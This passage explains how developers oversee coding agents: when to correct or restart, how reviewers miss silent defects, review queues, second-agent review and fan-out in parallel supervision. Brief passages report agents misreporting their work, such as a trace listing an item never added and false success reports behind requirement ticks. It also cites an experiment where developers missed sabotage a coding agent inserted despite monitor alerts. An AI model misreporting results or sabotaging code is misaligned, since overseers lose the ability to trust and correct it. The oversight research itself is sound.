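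A simple rule compares the two choices. Let K be the time the developer needs to write a correction and check whether it worked, q the chance that it works, and S the time a restart would take her. If she restarts whenever a correction fails, correcting first takes K + (1 − q) × S on average, and restarting at once takes S. She should therefore try a correction when

q > K / S.

Suppose a correction takes 6 minutes and a restart would take her 10. She should try the correction only if it has more than a 60% chance of working. In a long run, a restart might take an hour because she would have to repeat all the decisions she has made along the way, so a chance above 10% would be enough. For a run of about a minute, a restart might take 5 minutes, which is less than the correction, so she should always restart. Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study mostly delegated small tasks that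 agents finished quickly, so the two reports of failed corrections may not apply to runs of several hours.

A handoff note makes restarting easier because it preserves the decisions. The developer can also keep the good edits and replace only the conversation, by opening a new session with the corrected brief, the note and the current files. She has to change the brief, though, because an agent given the same two sentences will probably make the same plan.

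If she remembers the delivery charge while the agent is still working on the refund period, she should just send the correction, because no code depends on the mistake yet. If the agent has already written tests and help pages that promise automatic payment for every refund under $200, she would do better to undo those edits and start a new session with the exception in the brief.

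## Reviewing finished work: what people catch and what they miss

When a run ends, the developer has to decide from a diff, a trace and a final message whether to accept the change. A failed test would show her where to look, but the $90 refund is a silent defect. Every visible check passes, so she will find it only if she looks for it. In experiments from 2026, people reviewing plausible-looking finished work missed between about a third and two thirds of the errors, often after checking the work and with high confidence.

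### Finding errors in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its trace lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the browser had added only two items to the cart, but the trace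 listed three and the participant believed it.

These counts describe the person and the agent together. A wrong result can mean that the person overlooked the error, could not fix it, or decided not to bother. One participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The second study measured only error finding. Participants judged answers from finished runs and could see the full trace and one of three summaries. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. Another, the citation version, explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements an answer had to meet, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met.

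| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The percentages in the middle column are based on 12 judgements per summary, and those in the first column on about 23. Each summary was also paired with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the ranking. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent opened a sensible page but not whether it read the right number there. A flowchart of the refund session would show the agent finding the refund code, extending the period, removing the approval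 step and running the tests, and each step would look reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching places in the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

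g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / SD,

where M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ the average with the old one, SD the typical spread of individual values, and J a correction for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The spread was about 61.7 seconds and J is 0.97, so

g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65.

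The minus sign means the new display was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Across all answers, right and wrong, the time saved was smaller (g = −0.29).

Participants found errors sooner with the new display, but their accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77% of judgements (g = 0.18). The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). With 12 participants, all of these results are uncertain. The 95% interval for the speed-up includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88.

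### What a summary should show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had added the ticks by hand, marking a requirement as met whenever the agent reported success in its trace, even if the report was false. In the refund case, a tick beside "pays refunds under $200 without approval" would be correct, but the shop would still overpay.

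In the second study, participants praised the lists of assumptions, and one liked that they showed what else the agent could have done. The same participant objected that citations lead readers along the path the agent took, so they can check that path but don't compare it with another source. Several participants wanted to see what the agent had searched for but not found. In the third study, many participants relied heavily on the requirements, and participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work than in the experiment.

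The display in the third study marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. For the refund change, the most useful entry would be one marked unknown: "I could not check whether staff change the amount before they approve a refund." Putting this line above the completed work in a summary would give the developer a better chance of remembering the delivery charge than any list of the agent's actions. A harness could produce such entries by prompting the agent to list the facts outside the files that its result depends on.

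Hiding the process also causes problems. Participants using the list of requirements and assumptions returned to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some felt lost without the order of events. A summary therefore works better when each claim links to the step behind it, so the overseer can check a doubtful claim without reading the whole run.

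### Where checking breaks down

A second group of experiments had people review code and recorded what they did before accepting it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote one function per task. Two of the functions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

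Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defects, so the gap does not mean that five more minutes would have resolved the other defects.

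The researchers coded the participants' messages to the agent and their test runs to find the point at which each attempt stopped.

| What the participant did | Cases | Defect resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 | No |
| Checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| Examined a plausible risk, but not the one behind the defect | 5 | No |
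| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 | No |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | No |
| Recognised and fixed it after a check specific to the task | 26 | Yes |
| Found it by reading and editing the code | 2 | Yes |

Nearly everyone did some checking beyond what the task required, but the hardest part was thinking of the right test. In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. Of the 35 who produced evidence of the defect, 26 fixed it.

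One task resembles the refund case. The agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Asking the agent to "check the code" or running a test with a cancelled charge might not reveal this defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved the defect. Only 1 of 12 resolved a defect in a timetable task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks. The refund period has the same kind of boundary, between day 30 and day 31.

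The delivery charge is harder to find than either defect because the developer's two-sentence request contains nothing about delivery. The task descriptions in the experiment contained every requirement, so a careful reader could work out from them which test would reveal each defect.

### Automation bias and the effect of success

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It differs from complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has been reliable. A reviewer who doesn't open a diff because the last ten were fine is complacent, while one who doubts a line but accepts it because the agent sounded certain shows automation bias.

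An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers tentative evidence that people quickly become less cautious after an agent succeeds. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure. If it holds, a recent failure does little to protect against later defects from an agent that usually succeeds, because people will become less cautious after its next few correct results.

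Programming skill seemed to help, as the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners 17%. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. Everyone saw their results halfway through the session, and the share of resolved defects then rose from 28% to 51%. People checked about as often as before and remained just as confident, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found better. Practice with the setup may account for some of this improvement.

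People may miss more defects at work than in this study, where two thirds of the agent's functions were defective, enough to make most people suspicious. They may also miss fewer, because the participants had no stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant for more effort.

### Four shortcuts in the refund case

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed generally settled for a good-enough review, though some read every line of important code. The researchers describe four shortcuts the developers used, and regard them as necessary adaptations to the volume of work rather than laziness. Each shortcut saves time but works only under certain conditions.

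Several developers judged the work by its plan, and one did not care what the agent did "in between". This works only if the plan was right and the agent followed it. In the refund case the error is in the plan, so the developer would not find it by checking the finished work against the plan.

Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Bayes' rule shows how much a pass is worth. If correct changes always pass, the chance that a change with passing tests is defective is

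P(defect | pass) = d × (1 − s) / [d × (1 − s) + (1 − d)],

where d is the share of changes that have a defect and s the share of those defects that the tests detect. With d at 20% and s at 50%, a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to 11%. If the tests cannot detect a certain type of defect, s is zero for that type and a pass leaves its chance where it was. The refund agent wrote its new test from the same two sentences as its code, so s is zero for the delivery charge.

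One participant argued that people could stop reading the source code if the tests captured everything the product designers wanted and a human took full responsibility for them. That is reasonable, but the developer would still have to remember the delivery charge when reviewing the tests instead of the code.

A third shortcut is to skim for anything odd. One developer glanced at the name and inputs of every function before submitting code, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing component or a function nobody needs. But nothing in the refund diff looks odd, because the developer asked for every change in it.

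Developers tended to trust the agent where they knew least. One had released a feature in the programming language Go, which he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, and "they looked legit". The refund developer knows her billing service, but a contractor in his first week would also have to rely on whether the code looked right. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Given the refund developer's original request and the same files, two agents would probably both reuse the old calculation, so their agreement would not show whether the delivery charge was right.

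### When reviewers have twice as much to read

Shortcuts become more tempting as the amount of work grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that it had accepted into its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

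Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used the AI tools and kept growing with further use. Output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month. The added pull requests were also larger, and longer working time explains at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers are confident that AI raised output but not of exactly how much, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it.

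Each reviewer's workload doubled too. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Someone who approves a change silently may still have read it carefully, so this alone does not prove that reviewers paid less attention.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. This is good evidence against a surge of errors that break something visibly. It says much less about silent defects, because someone has to notice a defect before reverting it:

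revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of those that someone notices and reverts.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them have a defect, and developers notice and revert 60% of those. They revert 30 changes, or 3%, and 20 defects remain. Later the company merges 2,000 changes a month, 7.5% have a defect, and developers notice and revert only 40% of those. They revert 60 changes, which is still 3%, but now 90 defects remain. These numbers are invented. He and colleagues' data fit a harmless explanation equally well, in which the code was as good as before and automated review made up for what people no longer read. The revert rate does not show which explanation is correct. The share of AI-authored changes also rose fastest after November 2025, so problems that develop slowly had little time to appear before the data ended. At the shop, customers who receive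 $10 too much have little reason to complain, so the change could stay in place for months.

It is not clear that people generally review AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. In these organisations, a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for pull requests with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the data is weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

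Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of the survey respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% agreed that their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This is the right focus for the refund case, where the fault is in the intent, but the reviewer has to know what the shop intends. Respondents rated organisational support, such as writing down unwritten knowledge for the AI tools, among the most helpful remedies. They also favoured moving work back to the code's authors, who could check more of it before asking a colleague to review. About 9% of the people invited responded, so the survey may overrepresent developers with strong views.

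### Review by a second agent

An overloaded reviewer can also ask another agent to review the work first. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026), Claude and Codex reviewed each other's answers to 20 questions about an existing codebase. In 8 of the 20 cases (40%), the reviewing agent raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer if accepted. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 19% to 64%.

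In the pilot, Claude raised material points in 2 of its 10 reviews and Codex in 6 of its 10. They reviewed different sets of tasks, so these results do not show that Codex is the better reviewer. A Claude model decided which points were material, and an agent wrote the tasks. The pilot shows that a second agent can find something useful, but not how many errors the reviewers missed, which an overseer needs to know when a review finds nothing.

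An automated review can appear to have succeeded when it failed. In simulated runs, Xu and Chen's software counted a review as complete when only 1% of the text had reached the reviewer, as long as the reviewer returned a plausible verdict. The software also accepted verdicts from a reviewing program that ended with an error. Xu and Chen fixed both faults. Anyone who relies on automated review should record what the reviewer received and whether it finished, so that a failed review is not mistaken for a favourable one.

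Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied agents that were supposed to secure code. In 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, they confirmed 170 cases in which the code passed its functional checks but was still vulnerable. One agent, for example, limited the length of text from outside users but still ran that text as a system command. The tests had used only harmless text. Some of the systems used a model as a reviewer, but it did not stop the confirmed failures.

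The 170 silent failures show that model reviewers can miss serious flaws, but not how often they do. A run counted as a silent failure only if the flaw was still there at the end, so flaws that a reviewer caught and corrected are not included. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may do better.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. If the developer misses 60% of silent defects and an agent misses 50%, together they miss 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, provided their misses are unrelated. But the agent may miss every defect that depends on facts outside the files, in which case the two together still miss 60% of those. Xu and Chen cite an experiment by Song in which a different model and a fresh session of the same model found partly different sets of planted errors, so even a second session can help. They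 also cite tests by Xiang and colleagues in which changes made after a review made some answers worse. The overseer should therefore treat the review as advice and not let the reviewer rewrite the work unchecked.

A second agent would be more useful at the shop if it had information the first one lacked, such as examples of refunds staff had corrected. It could also write tests from the shop's refund policy before seeing the new code, so that it does not merely confirm the first agent's interpretation. Neither step is certain to save the developer time. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. But people with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to use AI this way, which could hide a benefit.

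### A review in four steps

The evidence suggests doing the review in a particular order. Suppose the developer has a test copy of the billing service and 20 minutes to review the refund change.

She spends the first five minutes writing down what the service should do, before she reads the agent's message or summary. Reading them first could sway her, since people in the experiments often accepted a result because the process looked reasonable. She writes exact results, such as "request on day 31: refused", because a vague aim like "refunds work" leads to the general kind of check that failed in 23 cases.

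Past refunds are a better source than her memory, because she may forget the delivery charge again. She looks for refunds where the calculated amount differs from what the customer received. A few differences of exactly $10 on orders with a cancelled item would reveal the rule even to someone who had never heard of it. Picking refunds at random would work poorly, because if 2% involve a cancelled item, a sample of ten includes at least one only 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the shop did not keep both amounts, she can pick one refund of each type and ask the staff how they handled it.

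She spends the next three minutes on the agent's assumptions. She asks the agent what it assumed about work outside the code when it made the change, and what information it looked for but could not find. She compares its list with what she learned from the past refunds. She can now see that any assumption that staff approve every amount unchanged is false. The agent may have left things out, so a short list is no reason to skip the next step.

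She then has seven minutes to test the exception and the boundaries. She enters the $130 order, cancels one item, returns the other two, and compares the result with the $80 she wrote down. The service pays $90. Comparing the result with a written figure matters because five participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment produced evidence of a defect without recognising it. She also tries refunds on days 30 and 31, and amounts just below and exactly at $200. After the agent corrects the code, she reruns the same tests, because some people recognise a defect but fail to fix it.

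In the last five minutes she can read 150 lines, at about 30 lines a minute, so she starts with the code that decides whether money goes out. She then reads deleted lines, which may have protected against something no test covers, and any changes to existing tests. She reads the agent's final message last and follows the links for any claim her own tests did not cover.

Nobody has tested these four steps together. The experiments support checks specific to the task fairly well, while the advice to write them before reading the agent's account is an inference from the reasons people gave for accepting wrong answers. The procedure also takes longer than a glance at the test results, so it suits changes that could do real damage. A longer review pays off on average when

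d × Δc × L > t,

where d is the chance of a defect, Δc the increase in the chance of catching it, L the loss it would cause and t the extra time. If 5% of such changes have a silent defect that would cost 1,200 minutes, and the longer review raises her chance of catching it from 40% to 70%, it is worth up to 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,200 = 18 extra minutes. For a change to the wording of a help page, where a mistake might cost 30 minutes, the same calculation gives less than half a minute, and she can just read the new text.

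## Supervising several agents at once

While one agent works on the refund change, the developer could wait or start a second agent on the login problem and a third on the emails and help pages. In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way, most of them researchers and research interns. They usually started another agent because they were waiting for the first. Eight typically ran three sessions at once. On average, the developers estimated that parallel sessions took up 45% of their coding time, nearly as much as work with a single agent. All 14 said that coordinating and watching the sessions took effort. One developer forgot what they had told the first agent by the time they got back to it.

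Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work. The idea comes from research on people who operate several robots.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can do without its operator. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Let T be the time it performs acceptably on its own and I the time the operator then needs to get it going again. One robot takes up a share I / (I + T) of the operator's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

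fan-out = (I + T) / I = T / I + 1.

If a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the developer's attention, it takes up 5/25 = 20% of her time. Her fan-out, the number of such agents she can supervise at once, is therefore 5. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain this calculation by counting how many interactions fit into the time an agent works alone. In those 20 minutes she can attend to four other agents for 5 minutes each, which makes five agents including the first.

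Five agents would take up all of the developer's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would take up 60% of her time and four would take up 80%, so she should supervise no more than three.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more finished work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it drives more slowly. If the coding agent took 40 minutes over the same task, fan-out would rise from 5 to 9, but nine slow agents would finish 12 tasks an hour, the same as five fast ones, because she would still spend 5 minutes on each task.

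The time alone also gets shorter when the operator demands better performance, as Crandall and colleagues note. The developer might leave an agent alone for 40 minutes on a prototype but only 10 on code that pays out money, and the shorter time would lower her fan-out to 3.

Fan-out also depends on how much the developer trusts the agent. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that older models confuse how long a robot can manage alone with how long the operator thinks it can, and so overestimate fan-out. A nervous developer who checks every 10 minutes on an agent that could work for 20 has a fan-out of 3. If she trusts the agent enough to leave it for 40 minutes, it spends the last 20 waiting for her or producing work she would reject.

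### Waiting and losing track

The simple formula assumes that the operator attends to each robot as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add the time W that it spends waiting, either because she is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed:

fan-out = T / (I + W) + 1.

Olsen and Goodrich count the time the developer needs to regain the thread as part of I. If this takes her 2 minutes, I rises from 5 to 7. If each agent also waits another 3 minutes for her, her fan-out falls to 20/(7 + 3) + 1 = 3. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining the thread limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If she needed 11 minutes, the time office workers took to resume a task after a chat message, she could keep only two agents at work even if they never had to wait.

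Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission in two 30-minute sessions, one busier than the other. Including waiting times in the formula reduced the predicted number of drones one person could control in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the display gave.

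Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The software inferred these lapses from inactivity, so it may also have counted time when operators had seen the problem and were still thinking. Only three people used each version of the display, so comparisons between the versions are weak.

One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed their attention. Another version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. This removed much of the routine work, but the predicted capacity still fell by 36%.

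Developers have similar trouble noticing when an agent needs them. Those interviewed by Long and colleagues most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, although both called for an immediate response. Some learned that an agent had been waiting for an answer only when they made a routine check.

### How coding agents differ from robots

The basic formula applies to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues offer a different test: the group is workable only if each robot can work alone for as long as the operator needs to attend to all the others. Suppose the refund agent can work alone for 10 minutes, and the login and email agents need 6 minutes of attention each. The developer spends 12 minutes on those two, so the refund agent has to wait for 2 minutes, even though there are only three agents.

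Coding agents also often depend on each other's work. Two agents may edit the same file, or one may need a result that the other has not produced yet. For instance, the emails to customers have to match the refund rules, so a developer who corrects the rules must also correct the emails, which takes 10 minutes in total instead of 5.

Olsen and Goodrich's simple robot stops when it meets a tree, but a coding agent with a wrong assumption may carry on and appear productive. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that is doing well judged by its current speed towards its target, but is driving into a dead end. The refund agent makes the same kind of progress when it extends the period, removes the approval step and passes its tests. By the formula's definition, its time alone ended when it planned to reuse the old calculation, but nothing on the screen shows this.

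Waiting, on the other hand, does less harm. A drone that waits may fly into danger, whereas a coding agent that stops to ask a question usually loses only time. The developer can therefore run more agents than the adjusted formula allows if she accepts that some will stand idle. A standard queueing model, designed for one mechanic who repairs several machines, shows how much she gains. If she has n agents, and the times alone and the times she spends on each vary randomly around averages of T and I, the share of her time that remains free is

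free share = 1 / Σ [n! / (n − k)!] × (I / T)ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to n.

The table uses the averages from before, 20 minutes alone and 5 minutes of attention.

| Agents | Share of her time taken up | Average wait for her attention | Agents attended to per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | None | 2.4 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 minutes | 6.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes | 9.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16.3 minutes | 11.6 |

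Going from three agents to five adds three interactions an hour, but going from five to eight adds only two and leaves the supervisor no time to think. The model is still optimistic because it keeps the time she spends on each agent at 5 minutes, however many she has to remember.

### How a review queue grows

In that model, each agent stops until the developer has dealt with its item, so eight agents can have at most eight items waiting for the developer. If agents go straight on to the next task, finished changes pile up for review with no such limit.

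Suppose one reviewer takes 8 minutes per change on average. Changes arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. The average wait before a review begins is

wait = s × u / (1 − u),

where s is the average review time and u the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At 6 changes an hour, u is 6 × 8/60 = 80%, and the wait is 8 × 0.8/0.2 = 32 minutes.

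| Changes per hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 67% | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 80% | 32 minutes |
| 7 | 93% | 112 minutes |
| 8 | More than 100% | Grows without limit |

One more change an hour adds 7 minutes to the wait at the top of the table and 80 minutes near the bottom. A busy reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a long review or several changes arriving close together.

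If each agent finishes a change every half hour, three agents produce 6 changes an hour, and the wait is 32 minutes. A fourth agent raises the total to 8 an hour, more than the 7.5 the reviewer can handle. Over an eight-hour day, she receives 64 changes on average and can review at most 60. With a fifth agent, at least 20 changes would be left over each day.

If every review took exactly 8 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply near full capacity. The waits are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty would take many working days to reach the 112-minute average.

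The quickest way to shorten the queue is to review faster. If 7 changes arrive an hour, cutting the average review from 8 minutes to 6 reduces the wait from 112 minutes to 14. But a reviewer under pressure from a queue is likely to spend less time thinking of the right test, which people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found the hardest part.

She can't simply let the extra changes through either, because she still has to answer for them. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared early adopters' writing from 2025 with a survey from 2026. By 2026, agents were doing much more of the work, but people were still accountable for it.

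A safer approach is to limit the queue by holding back new tasks. For example, the developer could wait to start another task while three changes are waiting for review. Agents already at work can still add to the queue, but with three agents it never exceeds five changes. The drawback is that some agents will sometimes be idle.

### Five practices for parallel work

Long and colleagues group what their interviewees did into five practices: plan, isolate, log, observe and triage. They stress that developers move back and forth between the practices, but the list is also a reasonable order for setting up a parallel run.

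*Planning* means choosing tasks that can run side by side and preparing what each agent needs to know. Interviewees commonly picked one main task to follow closely and checked the others later. The developer should first run the refund and login tasks together, since neither needs the other's result. She should hold the emails until she has approved the refund rules. Otherwise the email agent may promise every customer automatic payment of refunds under $200, although orders with a cancelled item still need approval.

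*Isolating* keeps agents from interfering with one another. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output, and some gave each agent its own copy of the code. One developer found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Agents with separate copies can't overwrite each other's files but can still make contradictory assumptions, so the order of dependent tasks still matters.

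*Logging* preserves what each agent was told, what it tried and what the developer decided. Seven interviewees kept such logs in text files and later gave them to new sessions as background. A handoff note for each agent serves the same purpose.

*Observing* means seeing the state of all agents without opening each one. Ten interviewees arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, but the windows were sometimes so small that the interviewees missed details. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between screens. With both arrangements, developers often missed an update when they turned away from their current task.

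*Triage* is deciding which agent to attend to next. Interviewees turned to an agent when it completed a task, asked for clarification, hit an error, or took longer than expected. For example, a deployment that should take three minutes but is still running after ten is worth checking.

Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways to choose which robot an operator attends to next. The system can show her each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may leave an urgent one waiting. It can show her all of them and let her pick, which leads to better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. Or it can calculate which robot most needs attention, but the result depends on how good the calculation is. For example, a system that selects robots that aren't making progress will keep sending her to one with a broken wheel, when she would do better to abandon it.

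The developer can improve on handling alerts in the order they appear by weighing the harm from delaying each item against the time it takes her. Suppose one agent has a question that takes a minute to answer, and another has finished a change that takes 20 minutes to review. Answering the question first delays the review by one minute, while doing the review first leaves an agent idle for 20. Short questions that hold up an agent should therefore usually come first. An agent working on a wrong guess is more urgent than either, because it adds to the work she will have to undo, but it doesn't alert her.

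People do not always act on a correct alert. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code and said they had not dwelt on the alerts.

### A controlled test of a dashboard

ParallelPilot supports all five practices. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another or would change the same file, and proposes an order. A logger saves and summarises each session. When the dashboard highlights an agent that is stuck or waiting, the developer replies in that agent's window.

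In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested the tool with 16 developers, 15 of whom called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small applications, with six coding tasks, or tickets, and a limit of 20 minutes for each. The developers used ParallelPilot for one application and only GitHub Copilot for the other, where they could still open several sessions and keep notes. The researchers varied the order and which tool went with which application.

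Ticket throughput rose by 63% with ParallelPilot. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it. Long and colleagues report p-values but no confidence intervals, so the intervals in the table are estimates calculated from the p-values.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
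| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 | −0.6 to 1.3 |
| Success in redirecting agents, from 1 to 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 | −0.6 to 0.9 |

The gain in throughput is probably real, but it could be as small as 25% or as large as 100%. The two ratings at the bottom did not rise significantly. With only 16 participants, the tool could have had no effect on control or improved it by as much as a point. Nine participants saw no difference between the setups in how easy the results were to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier with the ordinary setup.

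Besides the dashboard, participants received a plan from a capable model and watched a five-minute video about the five practices, and either could explain part of the gain. Six of the eight who started with ParallelPilot said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which probably made the difference look smaller. The limit of six tickets probably did too, because anyone who finished early could not complete more. Only a longer trial could show whether the advantage lasts on large projects, where people have more to forget between visits to an agent.

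Participants did not have to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket had led to a real change, but did not measure whether participants could tell good changes from bad ones. A developer using ParallelPilot completed 0.445 tickets a minute, or about 27 an hour. Reviewing those at 8 minutes each would take more than three and a half hours. Even an hour's tickets completed without the tool would take over two hours to review. These small tasks might need less time, but a reviewer keeping up with ParallelPilot would have just over 2 minutes for each.

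### What people lose when they only watch

People who hand over a process and only watch it tend to lose track of what it is doing, so they notice trouble later and find it harder to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Long and colleagues describe three levels of situational awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. ParallelPilot mainly improved perception. On a seven-point scale, participants' rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19. Their rating of how well they knew what each agent was working on rose only from 4.00 to 5.06, and that gain was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

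Several participants described what they had given up by using the dashboard. Two said that in their usual setup, switching sessions refreshed their memory, because they had to work out again what each agent was doing and how far it had got. The dashboard did this for them. One called it "giving up my internal representation", and another admitted to "not thinking as hard". A third tended to keep going when the tool showed a plan, and asked fewer follow-up questions. These remarks suggest why participants noticed more without feeling more in control, but they come from a few people after 20 minutes of use, and the study did not measure how well anyone understood the code.

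Cummings and Mitchell note that a person's awareness falls when several tasks compete for her attention, but also when she is bored or complacent. Reducing her workload through more automation therefore doesn't reliably keep her aware. Automation frees her from routine decisions, but in an unfamiliar situation she may not understand enough to tell whether it is working correctly. They also list loss of skill among automation's drawbacks. A developer who has read little of the billing code for six months will take longer to judge a change to it, so each agent will need more of her attention and her fan-out will fall.

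Automatic triage can add to the difficulty. Olsen and Goodrich warn that when the system directs an operator to a robot, she may need longer to understand its situation because she doesn't know why the system chose it. They cite Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which identified this as a key factor in the failure of some automated systems. An alert that includes the reason, such as "asks whether the 30-day period applies to orders delivered before the change", gives the developer a place to start, whereas with "needs attention" she has to find the reason herself.

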